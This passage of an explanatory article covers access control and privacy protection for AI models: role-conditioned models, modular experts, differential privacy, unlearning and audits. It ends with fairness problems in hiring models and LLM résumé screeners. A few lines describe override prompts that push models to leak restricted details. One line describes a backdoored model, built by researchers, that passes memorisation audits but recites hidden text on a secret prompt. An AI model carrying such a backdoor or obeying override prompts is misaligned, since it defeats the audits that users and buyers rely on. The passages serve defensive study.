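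The emails were in users' own folders, so the fault alone did not show them to anyone new. It did break a rule about what the software may process, which matters to a company that has promised a client to keep certain documents away from AI tools. Office365ITPros tested the repaired version by asking about a made-up project, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is harmless when it goes to the owner of the email, but a similar reply to a colleague asking about the supervisor's warning would reveal that relevant content existed.

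### Rebuilding permissions inside a model

Retrieval avoids the problem by keeping restricted information out of the weights. Some researchers have tried to put it in the weights and still control who can access it.

One way to preserve permissions is to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights common in fine-tuning, for each permission group. *AdapterSwap* (2024) divides the data by access level, trains one adapter on each part and combines them on top of a shared model. The employer could train one adapter on HR files and load it only for the three people in HR. An adapter is a stored object with known sources, so an ordinary access rule can govern it. Jayaraman and colleagues propose three mechanisms that also rely on small sets of extra weights, and a measure called access advantage to test whether the mechanisms keep groups apart. One version uses membership inference,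 and the other compares how useful the model is to people with and without access.

Adapters cost much less than whole models, but the number of groups can grow quickly. If staff can belong to any combination of ten departments, there are 1,023 possible groups, so a company would have to either combine ten adapters well or train many more. The company would also have to retrain an adapter whenever a file used to train it moved to another group. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* criticises adapters for scaling poorly when permissions change.

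A second approach is to train one model to answer according to the user's role. *SudoLM* (2024) trains a model to use its restricted knowledge only if the query contains a secret key. It reports success in two test settings, but it has only one level of access and leaves finer distinctions to future work. The key works like a shared password, so anyone who learns it can get all the restricted knowledge. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares two classifiers with a model that generates its answers according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) argues that such research has used small, simplified datasets, and that models which seem to respect access limits may fail on real data or detailed policies.

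In all of these, the restricted information stays in weights that everyone queries, and its protection depends on the model behaving as trained. Role training is therefore a poor substitute for access control, though it may be a useful second layer.

Sun and colleagues designed their method as a layer of this kind. They compared a model's internal activity with and without permission instructions and found that most of the difference lay along a few directions. In the Qwen model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the difference. The method trains a small adjustment along these directions for each permission level, without changing the model's original weights. Disclosure of restricted details fell to 0% of answers for the Llama model and 2.5% for the Qwen model. With added prompts designed to override the rules, the Llama model disclosed restricted details in 1% of answers, compared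 with 14% with written rules alone. The adjustments add about 0.002% to the number of weights and hardly slow the model down.

Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and say the method should strengthen existing access control, not replace it. Their tests put the restricted details in passages supplied with the question, so the results do not show whether the method would prevent a model from revealing something it had learned in fine-tuning.

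One attempt to preserve the permissions of sources is a modular model, whose data-specific parts the operator can switch off. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public data. Each data owner copies part of it and trains the copy, called an expert, on private data without having to share that data. The public model stays fixed during this training. The operator then joins the experts into one model, in which a small component called a router chooses which experts process each piece of text. Removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, with no further training. When the researchers removed the expert on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

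With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the joined model scored an average of 47.8 on a set of standard tests, against 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computing power in training. When trained on half the data, with the same computing power as the joined model, it scored 46.3. The modular design therefore loses little accuracy, but a version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per query as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

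Switching experts on and off controls access to a whole dataset, and anyone allowed to use an expert can still try to extract the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues tested this by trying ten times to extract each of 10,000 mathematical documents. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from the joined model, 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data alone, and 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data. They recommend extra privacy protection in training if the data is sensitive.

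It is also unclear whether the design would work with as little data as an employer has. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The 10,000 job applications, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, total 10 million tokens, or 1/5,000 of that amount.

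## Methods that limit what a model reveals

An employer that cannot attach permissions to what a model has learned can try to limit how much the model learns from each person, or filter its answers to recruiters. Differential privacy limits this learning and has the strongest theory behind it. Simpler options are to collect less data, remove duplicates, make the model unlearn particular records, or filter its answers. Filtering changes only the answers, not the model's weights.

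### The definition of differential privacy

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so running the same program twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the possible results.

Let *M* be the training program, *D* the employer's 10,000 applications, and *D′* the same applications without the one from the woman who mentioned cancer treatment. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

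Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every set *S* of possible results and every two datasets that differ in one record, whichever of the two is *D*.

- Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the probability that training on *D* gives a result in *S*. For example, *S* could be all the models that give the woman's rejection a probability above 0.6.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε is 0, her application makes no difference. If ε is 1, it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, about 3,000 times. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, reports that specialists consider values below ten reasonable and values below one strong.
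- δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be less than one divided by the number of records, here 0.0001. At 0.0001, the definition would permit a program that publishes one complete application chosen at random.

The differential privacy guarantee applies to the training program, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model. Unlike an access rule, it does not depend on who is using the model. It holds for someone who queries the model a million times, and Abadi and colleagues designed their method to hold even against someone who has the weights and controls the rest of the training data.

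Even when differential privacy works, a model can still learn that the employer rejects people with employment gaps, and a recruiter can apply that pattern to someone whose record was never in the data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* that differential privacy does not guard against copying the model itself, since it protects the training data.

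### Private training, step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Suppose the employer uses it to train the simple scoring model. The woman's application has four features with the value 1, including cancer treatment. The model gives her a probability of 0.5, and the recorded decision is a rejection.

1. The program draws a random sample, in which each application has a 1% chance of inclusion. That makes about 100 applications.
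2. For each application separately, it calculates the changes that this application would make to the weights, before multiplying by the step size η. Apart from the sign, this list of changes is the application's gradient. For the woman, it is −0.5 for each of her four features.
3. It clips each gradient. The length of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squares, here √(4 × 0.25) = 1. If the limit *C* is 0.5, the program halves her changes to −0.25 each. It leaves gradients shorter than 0.5 alone.
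4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. The noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ*C*. If σ is 4, that is 2.
5. It divides the result by 100, multiplies it by η and updates the weights. Then it draws a new sample.

Only the woman's application affects the weight on cancer treatment, and its change of −0.25 is small compared with the noise of 2. If 40 applications in the sample list a forklift licence and each raises the weight on it by 0.25, they raise it by 10 in total, which is well above the noise. This gap widens over 10,000 steps, because consistent changes add up in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number. The program draws the woman's application about 100 times, so in this example it changes the weight on cancer treatment by at most 25 in total, compared with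 noise of 2 × √10,000 = 200.

With η at 0.1, the weight on cancer treatment ends up around ±0.2, and her application accounts for at most 0.025 of that. This protects her, but if the weight is −0.2, the probability for the next applicant who mentions cancer treatment drops from 0.5 to 0.45 by chance.

The program has to clip each gradient before combining them. Ordinary training often clips the average instead, which limits the influence of the whole sample but not that of one unusual application. Handling every gradient separately makes private training slower and more expensive.

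The last part is accounting for the privacy budget. Each step uses up some of it, and a calculation called a privacy accountant works out the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example that fits the employer, with 1% samples, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. For the same training, the best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26, because their proof was tighter. A published ε is an upper limit on what the training reveals, and a loose proof can make it much too high.

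The employer could also use the privacy budget once, to train a model that writes artificial applications, and then train the screening model on those. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends this approach partly because staff can then read, label and correct the artificial data without using any more of the budget.

### What a given budget rules out

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let *S* be the set of models for which a test flags the woman as a member. The probability of *S* when the employer trained on her application is the test's detection rate, and its probability when the employer did not is the false-alarm rate. So

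detection rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-alarm rate + δ

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, analyse a similar limit for extraction. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the chance of extracting a secret from the model is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ. The table applies both limits but omits δ.

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | Highest chance of naming a random six-digit number in one guess |
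|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (298%) | 0.3% |
| 19.61 | 330 million | No limit | No limit |

With ε at 2, a test that wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 can find at most about 0.74% of members. With ε at 8, the formula gives 298% at the same false-alarm rate, so it sets no limit. Swapping *D* and *D′* in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. The last row shows the budget the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 census release, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

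Even a budget of ε = 2 lets a well-informed attacker learn something about who is in the training data. Leaving δ aside, a test result can multiply the odds that a person is in the data by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A boss who thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee applied elsewhere could become at most 88% sure.

The table also shows that a budget of 8 still makes a random six-digit number very hard to extract, although it allows almost any membership test. The protection is weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If someone could guess an applicant's diagnosis one time in 20, an ε of 2 would allow a success rate of up to 37%, and an ε of 8 would allow nearly 100%. A large budget may therefore protect the woman's phone number but not her diagnosis.

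### Why practice can be better than the bound

Differential privacy's guarantee covers the worst case, so it must hold even if an attacker knows every other record, and even for the most unusual record anyone could add. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD, a method for training models with differential privacy, protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, whereas users of a deployed model see only its outputs. A recruiter who logs in to use such a model is therefore a much weaker attacker than the one the guarantee assumes.

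Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between one and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models of one to two billion weights for three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text before a planted address or number and checked whether it produced that detail. Models given ordinary training produced many of the details, but those given private training at ε = 5 produced none in 9,600 attempts (800 details, four models and three training runs of each).

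The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It covers a single record. For a phone number that appears in 50 records, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 250, which provides effectively no protection. The models could therefore have leaked the repeated numbers without violating the guarantee, but they did not. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed.

Clipping without noise reduces accuracy only slightly, and in tests it delayed leakage in some models. For Gemma 3, however, extraction of details repeated 50 times rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, so clipping alone is not a safe substitute for clipping with noise.

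Membership tests are less reassuring. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a strong test on models fine-tuned with and without privacy protection. Without protection, the test's AUC was close to 1. With ε at 8, it averaged 0.73 on data unlike the model's original training data and 0.78 on data that resembled it. A weaker test, which lacked a comparison model fine-tuned on similar data, scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

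In their results for ε = 0.1, the strong test had an average AUC of 0.61 to 0.64, but such a small privacy budget should limit it to about 0.55 if members and non-members come from the same population. Something other than permitted leakage must therefore explain part of the result. Members may have differed from non-members in some other way, the researchers may have raised the scores a little by reporting the best of several settings, or the private training may have had a fault. The same problems could have inflated the figures for ε = 8, though the guarantee does permit those figures.

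### One record, one sequence or one person

A privacy budget always applies to a unit. If the unit is one application, *D* and *D′* differ by one application, and someone who applied five times gets less protection than someone who applied once. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the general conversion. If each record has a guarantee of (ε, δ), a person with *k* records has a budget of *k*ε and a δ of

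δ × (e<sup>*k*ε</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, five applications give a budget of 10 and a δ of about 3.4%. For one application, the guarantee limited a membership test with 0.1% false alarms to a detection rate of 0.74%. For five, it sets no limit. This conversion is pessimistic. Che and colleagues prove that, when δ is 0, the true limit for repeated copies is always lower, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) describes such general conversions as loose. Still, the people with the most records get the weakest protection. In the Enron email dataset that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two emails in the training data and the busiest had 5,049.

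The employer can instead make the person, rather than the application, the unit of protection. The program then combines all of a person's gradients before clipping, so that someone with five applications has no more influence than someone with one. Alternatively, the employer can cap the number of records per person and add more noise. Allowing five applications each would require five times as much noise, which in the example above is 10 per step, as large as the push from all 40 licensed drivers.

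Chua and colleagues measured how much this protection reduces a model's performance by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, and calculating its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity is better. The loss depends heavily on the data. On the Enron emails, with up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 with ε at 8 and 35.2 with ε at 1. On summaries of books, with the book as the unit, it was 25.6 without privacy, 27.0 with ε at 8 and 27.3 with ε at 1.

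Protecting everything a person wrote does not protect what others wrote about them. If three colleagues mention a woman's illness in their emails, those emails are the colleagues' records, not hers.

Near, Darais and colleagues at NIST published guidelines on checking claims of differential privacy in March 2025. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software makes it impossible to identify anyone. A buyer should ask for the values of ε and δ and the unit of privacy.

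### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first model of that size trained this way. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 770 words. A long document can span many sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. Multiplying ε by the number of copies gives a bound of 14 for text that appeared seven times.

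Google used about 518,000 sequences in each training step, on 2,048 chips, to keep the noise small relative to what the model learned. It then ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of training text and found no memorisation, even when it counted near matches. It did detect memorisation in every earlier and later Gemma model it compared, all of which were trained without the noise.

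VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without privacy protection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. On trivia questions, they scored 11.2% and 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The older GPT-2 also outscored it on HellaSwag, with 47.9%.

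In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models for encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into single claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims by the differentially private VaultGemma were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL got 39.1%, although it was trained before those Wikipedia articles existed.

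Some of this loss is inherent in differential privacy, which treats a fact that appears in only one document the same way as a secret that does. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε at 13 or below, it learned no facts even at 60 appearances. Where the models had not learned a fact, they made false claims.

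Private fine-tuning reduces a model's accuracy less than private training from scratch, because the model has already learned the language. When Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on new Wikipedia articles, it kept its knowledge from earlier training but learned less from the articles than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. On articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The untuned model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had apparently added nothing to its knowledge of the subject.

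Noor and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy at ε = 5. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, a Llama model scored 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% after private training, while Gemma 2 fell from 86.5% to 73.8%. These figures may overstate the loss, because the study used batches of only 64 examples for every method to keep the comparison fair, and private training generally needs much larger ones. Private training can also reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others.

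An employer that fine-tunes a model privately protects only its own applicants. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised other people's details. Training the original model privately does not protect the data used in later fine-tuning either. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy protection, it revealed 45.8% of the details that they had planted 50 times.

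### Collecting less and removing duplicates

The employer could leave the cover letters out of training and use only job history, licences and location. This keeps the letters out of the weights without needing a proof. The earlier experiment with novels showed this, since nobody could extract a book published after the developers had collected their data. However, the model would learn nothing from the letters. Removing only the names and phone numbers would let it learn more but would protect applicants less, because the rest of a letter can still identify its writer.

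Removing duplicates from the training data also acts on the weights. Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 details in separate training runs of Gemma 2. They extracted none of the details when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 90% when each appeared ten times. But Gemma 3 leaked almost nothing until details appeared 20 times.

This is good evidence for removing duplicates, which takes little effort, and the employer should do it whatever other measures it takes. But deleting exact copies misses an applicant who changes a sentence between applications, and a phone number can recur in records that are otherwise different. Noor and colleagues also made only three passes over the data, so their program trained 15 times on a detail that appeared five times. A program that makes 25 passes trains 25 times on a detail that appears only once. Che and colleagues describe removing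 duplicates as a partial remedy.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It may look for patterns such as phone numbers, or compare the answer with the training data and block close matches. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who steals them can get the answers it would have blocked.

Che and colleagues say that filters for word-for-word copying mask memorisation and provide "only a false sense of privacy". A filter that searches for the woman's exact sentences would miss an answer that says in other words that she had cancer. Blocking can also disclose information. If the filter refuses passages only when they appear in the training data, a persistent user can submit guesses and learn from the refusals which ones are there, much as a refused salary query can reveal the highest salary.

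Filters still help prevent accidental disclosure. If a filter removes phone numbers, a recruiter who isn't trying to extract personal data will probably never see one. The strictest filter returns only the score, but even a score can help someone test whether a person's data was used to train the model.

### Unlearning

Vassilev and colleagues divide unlearning into exact methods, which retrain the model from scratch or from a version saved before it was trained on the record, and approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights to remove the record's influence.

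Exact unlearning does remove the information from the weights, but retraining takes a lot of computation. The employer can reduce this by splitting the 10,000 applications into ten equal groups in advance, training a separate model on each and averaging their scores. If the woman asks for deletion, the employer retrains only one model, on 999 applications, which is a tenth of the work. However, each model learns from less data, and the saving disappears if ten people in ten different groups ask in the same week.

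Deleting a record from a model can itself reveal information about that record. Someone who kept a copy of the old model could compare its answers with the new model's, just as the manager compared two average salaries, and see what the deletion changed. Private training reduces this risk because it limits how much any single record affects the model.

Approximate unlearning takes much less computation, but it is often unclear what it has removed. Che and colleagues cite studies in which models that had passed as unlearned reproduced the text they were meant to forget after a little fine-tuning on loosely related public data. In those cases the method had suppressed the answers but left much of the information in the weights. Che and colleagues also show that a model can forget a text by one measure and keep it by another, so a developer who reports successful unlearning needs to say which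 test the model passed.

### Auditing with planted records

Planting made-up records in the training data and then trying to extract them from the model measures how much it leaks, but removes nothing from the weights or the answers. This test can also expose mistakes in private training, where a small programming error can void the privacy guarantee without any visible sign.

Suppose the employer invents 2,000 applications, adds 1,000 of them to the training data at random and holds back the rest. A membership test flags 200 of the planted ones (20%) and ten of the others (1%). Rearranging the limit on membership tests gives

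ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

which here is ln 20, or about 3. If the vendor of the training software promised an ε of 2, detection should not have exceeded 7.4%, and something is probably wrong with the program. (A proper audit would allow for sampling error.) If the test had flagged only 1% of the planted applications, that would not have proved the promise, because a better test might find more.

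Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing alongside the mathematical analysis, since the analysis gives an upper bound on leakage and the audit gives a lower bound, and the two can be far apart. The choice of test also matters. Noor and colleagues checked whether three common scores, all based on how well a model predicts a planted detail, could identify the details they had extracted. Two of the scores had an AUC of about 0.69, and the third, at 0.54, did little better than guessing. An employer that wants to know whether a model will reveal phone numbers should therefore try to extract them.

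A dishonest developer can defeat such audit scores. Che and colleagues built a model that passed the usual audits but recited a hidden text word for word when given one special prompt. This requires control over training, which an ordinary applicant or recruiter does not have, but a company that buys a fine-tuned model relies on a supplier with that control.

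## Unfair results from a system with no security failure

Suppose the employer trains its screening model with differential privacy, removes duplicate applications and filters the model's answers, so that no recruiter learns anything about a past applicant. The model can still score women below equally qualified men, because its scores depend on what it learned to predict and which examples it learned from.

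### Error, unequal results and discrimination

The word "bias" has several meanings, and arguments about hiring software often switch between them. In statistics, it means systematic error. A model that scores every applicant ten points too low is biased in this sense, even though it treats all groups alike.

Unequal results are differences in what groups receive, such as the share of each group that a model shortlists. They can arise without any error. If a job requires a forklift licence, and 50% of the men who apply have one but only 20% of the women, a model that checks licences perfectly will shortlist men two and a half times as often as women.

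Whether a difference in results is unlawful discrimination is a legal question that depends on the country, the reason for the difference and whether the employer can justify the requirement, for instance by showing that the job involves driving a forklift.

Researchers who study AI often include both errors and results in their definitions of bias. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to different outcomes for different groups. Most people would add that the difference has to be unfair, and statistics alone cannot show whether it is.

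### Where the bias comes from

The employer's model learns to predict recruiters' decisions, not how well applicants would do the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications applied in the past, and recruiters hired 600 of the men and 400 of the women. A model that predicts these decisions accurately gives each man a 0.6 probability of being hired and each woman 0.4. Because it makes no systematic error in predicting the decisions, it repeats their unfairness when it scores new applicants.

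Deleting the field for sex only partly helps. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 women mention playing netball and none of the men do. Recruiters hired 40% of those women (120) and 52% of the other 1,700 applicants (880). A model whose only input is whether a résumé mentions netball gives those 300 women a 0.40 probability of being hired and everyone else 0.52. The other 700 women gain from the deletion because the model cannot distinguish them from men. Netball is a proxy here, meaning a variable that stands in for sex.

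Stand-in variables can be hard to recognise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work differently for people who seldom see a doctor.

Unrepresentative data can cause bias even if every past decision was fair. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had gaps in their work history, and 30% of those men but 60% of those women were suitable for the job, perhaps because more of the women had been on parental leave. A model with a single weight for gaps, and no other information, learns the combined figure of 33%. This is three percentage points too high for the men and 27 too low for the women. The overall error looks small because there are few women.

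The best-known case was caused by the choice of target, the quantity the model learns to predict. US health systems use algorithms to pick patients with complex health needs for programmes that give extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. It gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that at the 97th percentile they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average.

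The algorithm predicted the cost of future care about equally well for Black and White patients. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. A Black patient whose care costs $5,000 is therefore sicker, on average, than a White patient whose care costs the same. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

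Anyone who checked the algorithm's predictions only against actual costs would have found little wrong. The employer could have the same problem whether it chooses to predict whom recruiters would hire, who stays for two years or who gets good reviews from a manager, because prejudice could affect any of these.

### Two thousand applicants

Now suppose the employer knows who is qualified. It has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 are qualified.

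| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of the shortlist that is qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate (share of the qualified who are shortlisted) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of the unqualified who are shortlisted) | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants who are shortlisted) | 50% | 20% |

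The employer can correctly say that shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, and that qualified applicants from both groups are equally likely to be shortlisted. A critic can also correctly say that an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, and that group B's selection rate is 40% of group A's.

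The ratio of 0.4 is well below a common rule of thumb in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, meaning unequal results that the employer may have to justify. The rule may not last, since the Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review.

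The table also assumes that the employer's records of who is qualified are correct. Suppose 400 people in group B were qualified, but past recruiters wrongly marked half of them as unqualified. The model shortlists 160 of the 200 marked qualified, and if it shortlists the other 200 at the same 5% rate as everyone else marked unqualified, it adds ten more. It has then shortlisted 170 of the 400 qualified people, or 42.5%, while the employer's figures still show a detection rate of 80%.

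### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict between the measures is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified (the base rate), *t* the detection rate and *v* the precision. In a group of *N* applicants:

1. The model shortlists *Npt* qualified applicants.
2. They make up a share *v* of the shortlist, so the whole shortlist has *Npt*/*v* people, and the selection rate is *pt*/*v*.
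3. The unqualified people on the shortlist are the rest, *Npt*/*v* − *Npt* = *Npt*(1 − *v*)/*v*.
4. The group has *N*(1 − *p*) unqualified applicants. Dividing gives

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model shortlists no unqualified applicants or nobody. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that such fairness criteria conflict in tools that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

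The employer can equalise different measures, but doing so leaves some people worse off. To give group B a false-positive rate of 20% and keep the detection rate at 80%, the model would have to shortlist 160 unqualified people from group B, and only half of that group's shortlist would be qualified. To reach a selection ratio of 0.8 without changing anything for group A, it would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, of whom at most 200 could be qualified. It could also reach that ratio by leaving group B's shortlist unchanged and shortlisting only 250 people from group A. At 80% precision, that would reject 300 of group A's 500 qualified applicants.

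Returning scores instead of a shortlist does not avoid the problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that scores generally cannot be both calibrated and balanced across two groups. Calibration means that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. Balance means that the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, as is the average score of unqualified people.

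If scores are calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. For group A, 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, so *x* + *y* = 1. For group B, 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so 4*x* + *y* = 1. Together, these equations give *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every unqualified applicant would have to score 0 and every qualified applicant 1, which requires a model that never makes a mistake.

The gap in false-positive rates shrinks as the base rates get closer, so these results do not show that fairness is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the same precision and detection rate give false-positive rates of 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would argue about. The same arithmetic applies to human recruiters.

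### What a security review would find

A security specialist who reviewed the system after it had scored all 2,000 applicants would find no security failure. Only authorised recruiters saw the applications and scores, so confidentiality held. Nobody altered the applications, recorded decisions or model weights without permission, so integrity held too. The model was available whenever a recruiter needed it. Authentication confirmed each recruiter's identity, access control allowed only permitted queries, and encryption protected the files.

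Stricter controls would not have changed who got an interview. The model would have produced the same scores if the employer had let half as many recruiters query it or had used homomorphic encryption. The cause in the hospital case was also a design decision, the choice to predict cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues considered defensible in some respects.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also separate the two in *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of résumé screeners. They test whether a model assesses qualifications properly and whether it obeys rules about who may change the screening criteria, and they point out that passing one test does not show that a model would pass the other.

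### Experiments with language models

Many employers would skip the training and ask a general language model to judge résumés. Researchers test such models much as economists test human recruiters, with applications that are identical except for the name or other signs of sex or ethnicity. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

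In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call applicants about real US jobs, using 24,024 matched pairs of profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) recommended calling applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results were marginal. Ten of the 12 newer models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

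Other experiments found different results, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a study in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than otherwise identical men, and gave Black men about 0.30 points less than White men. So it favoured men when asked for a yes or no, and women when asked for a score. The résumés, the instructions and perhaps the model versions also differed, so the type of question may not be the whole explanation.

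If the employer interviews everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of applicants, a gap of a third of a point lowers a Black man's chance of an interview by 1.4 percentage points. The selection ratio would be around 0.96, far above four-fifths, so the four-fifths rule would not flag it. VoxDev estimates that a gap of this size could affect 150,000 Black men in the United States if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs.

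Most of the other studies also found that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by the researcher David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models did so across 70 professions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that this results from developers' efforts to correct bias after the main training. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither study tested the cause. Systems that pick résumés by similarity of meaning can behave differently. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found that some of them disadvantaged Black men in particular.

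Keita and colleagues found the opposite for pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, for every model and every ethnic group. However, the versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "technical" in the male ones and "understanding" in the female ones, to match how people often describe men and women.

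On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-style wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest was a response to the wording rather than to sex itself, but if women do tend to use the female-style wording, it acts as a proxy for sex, much like netball.

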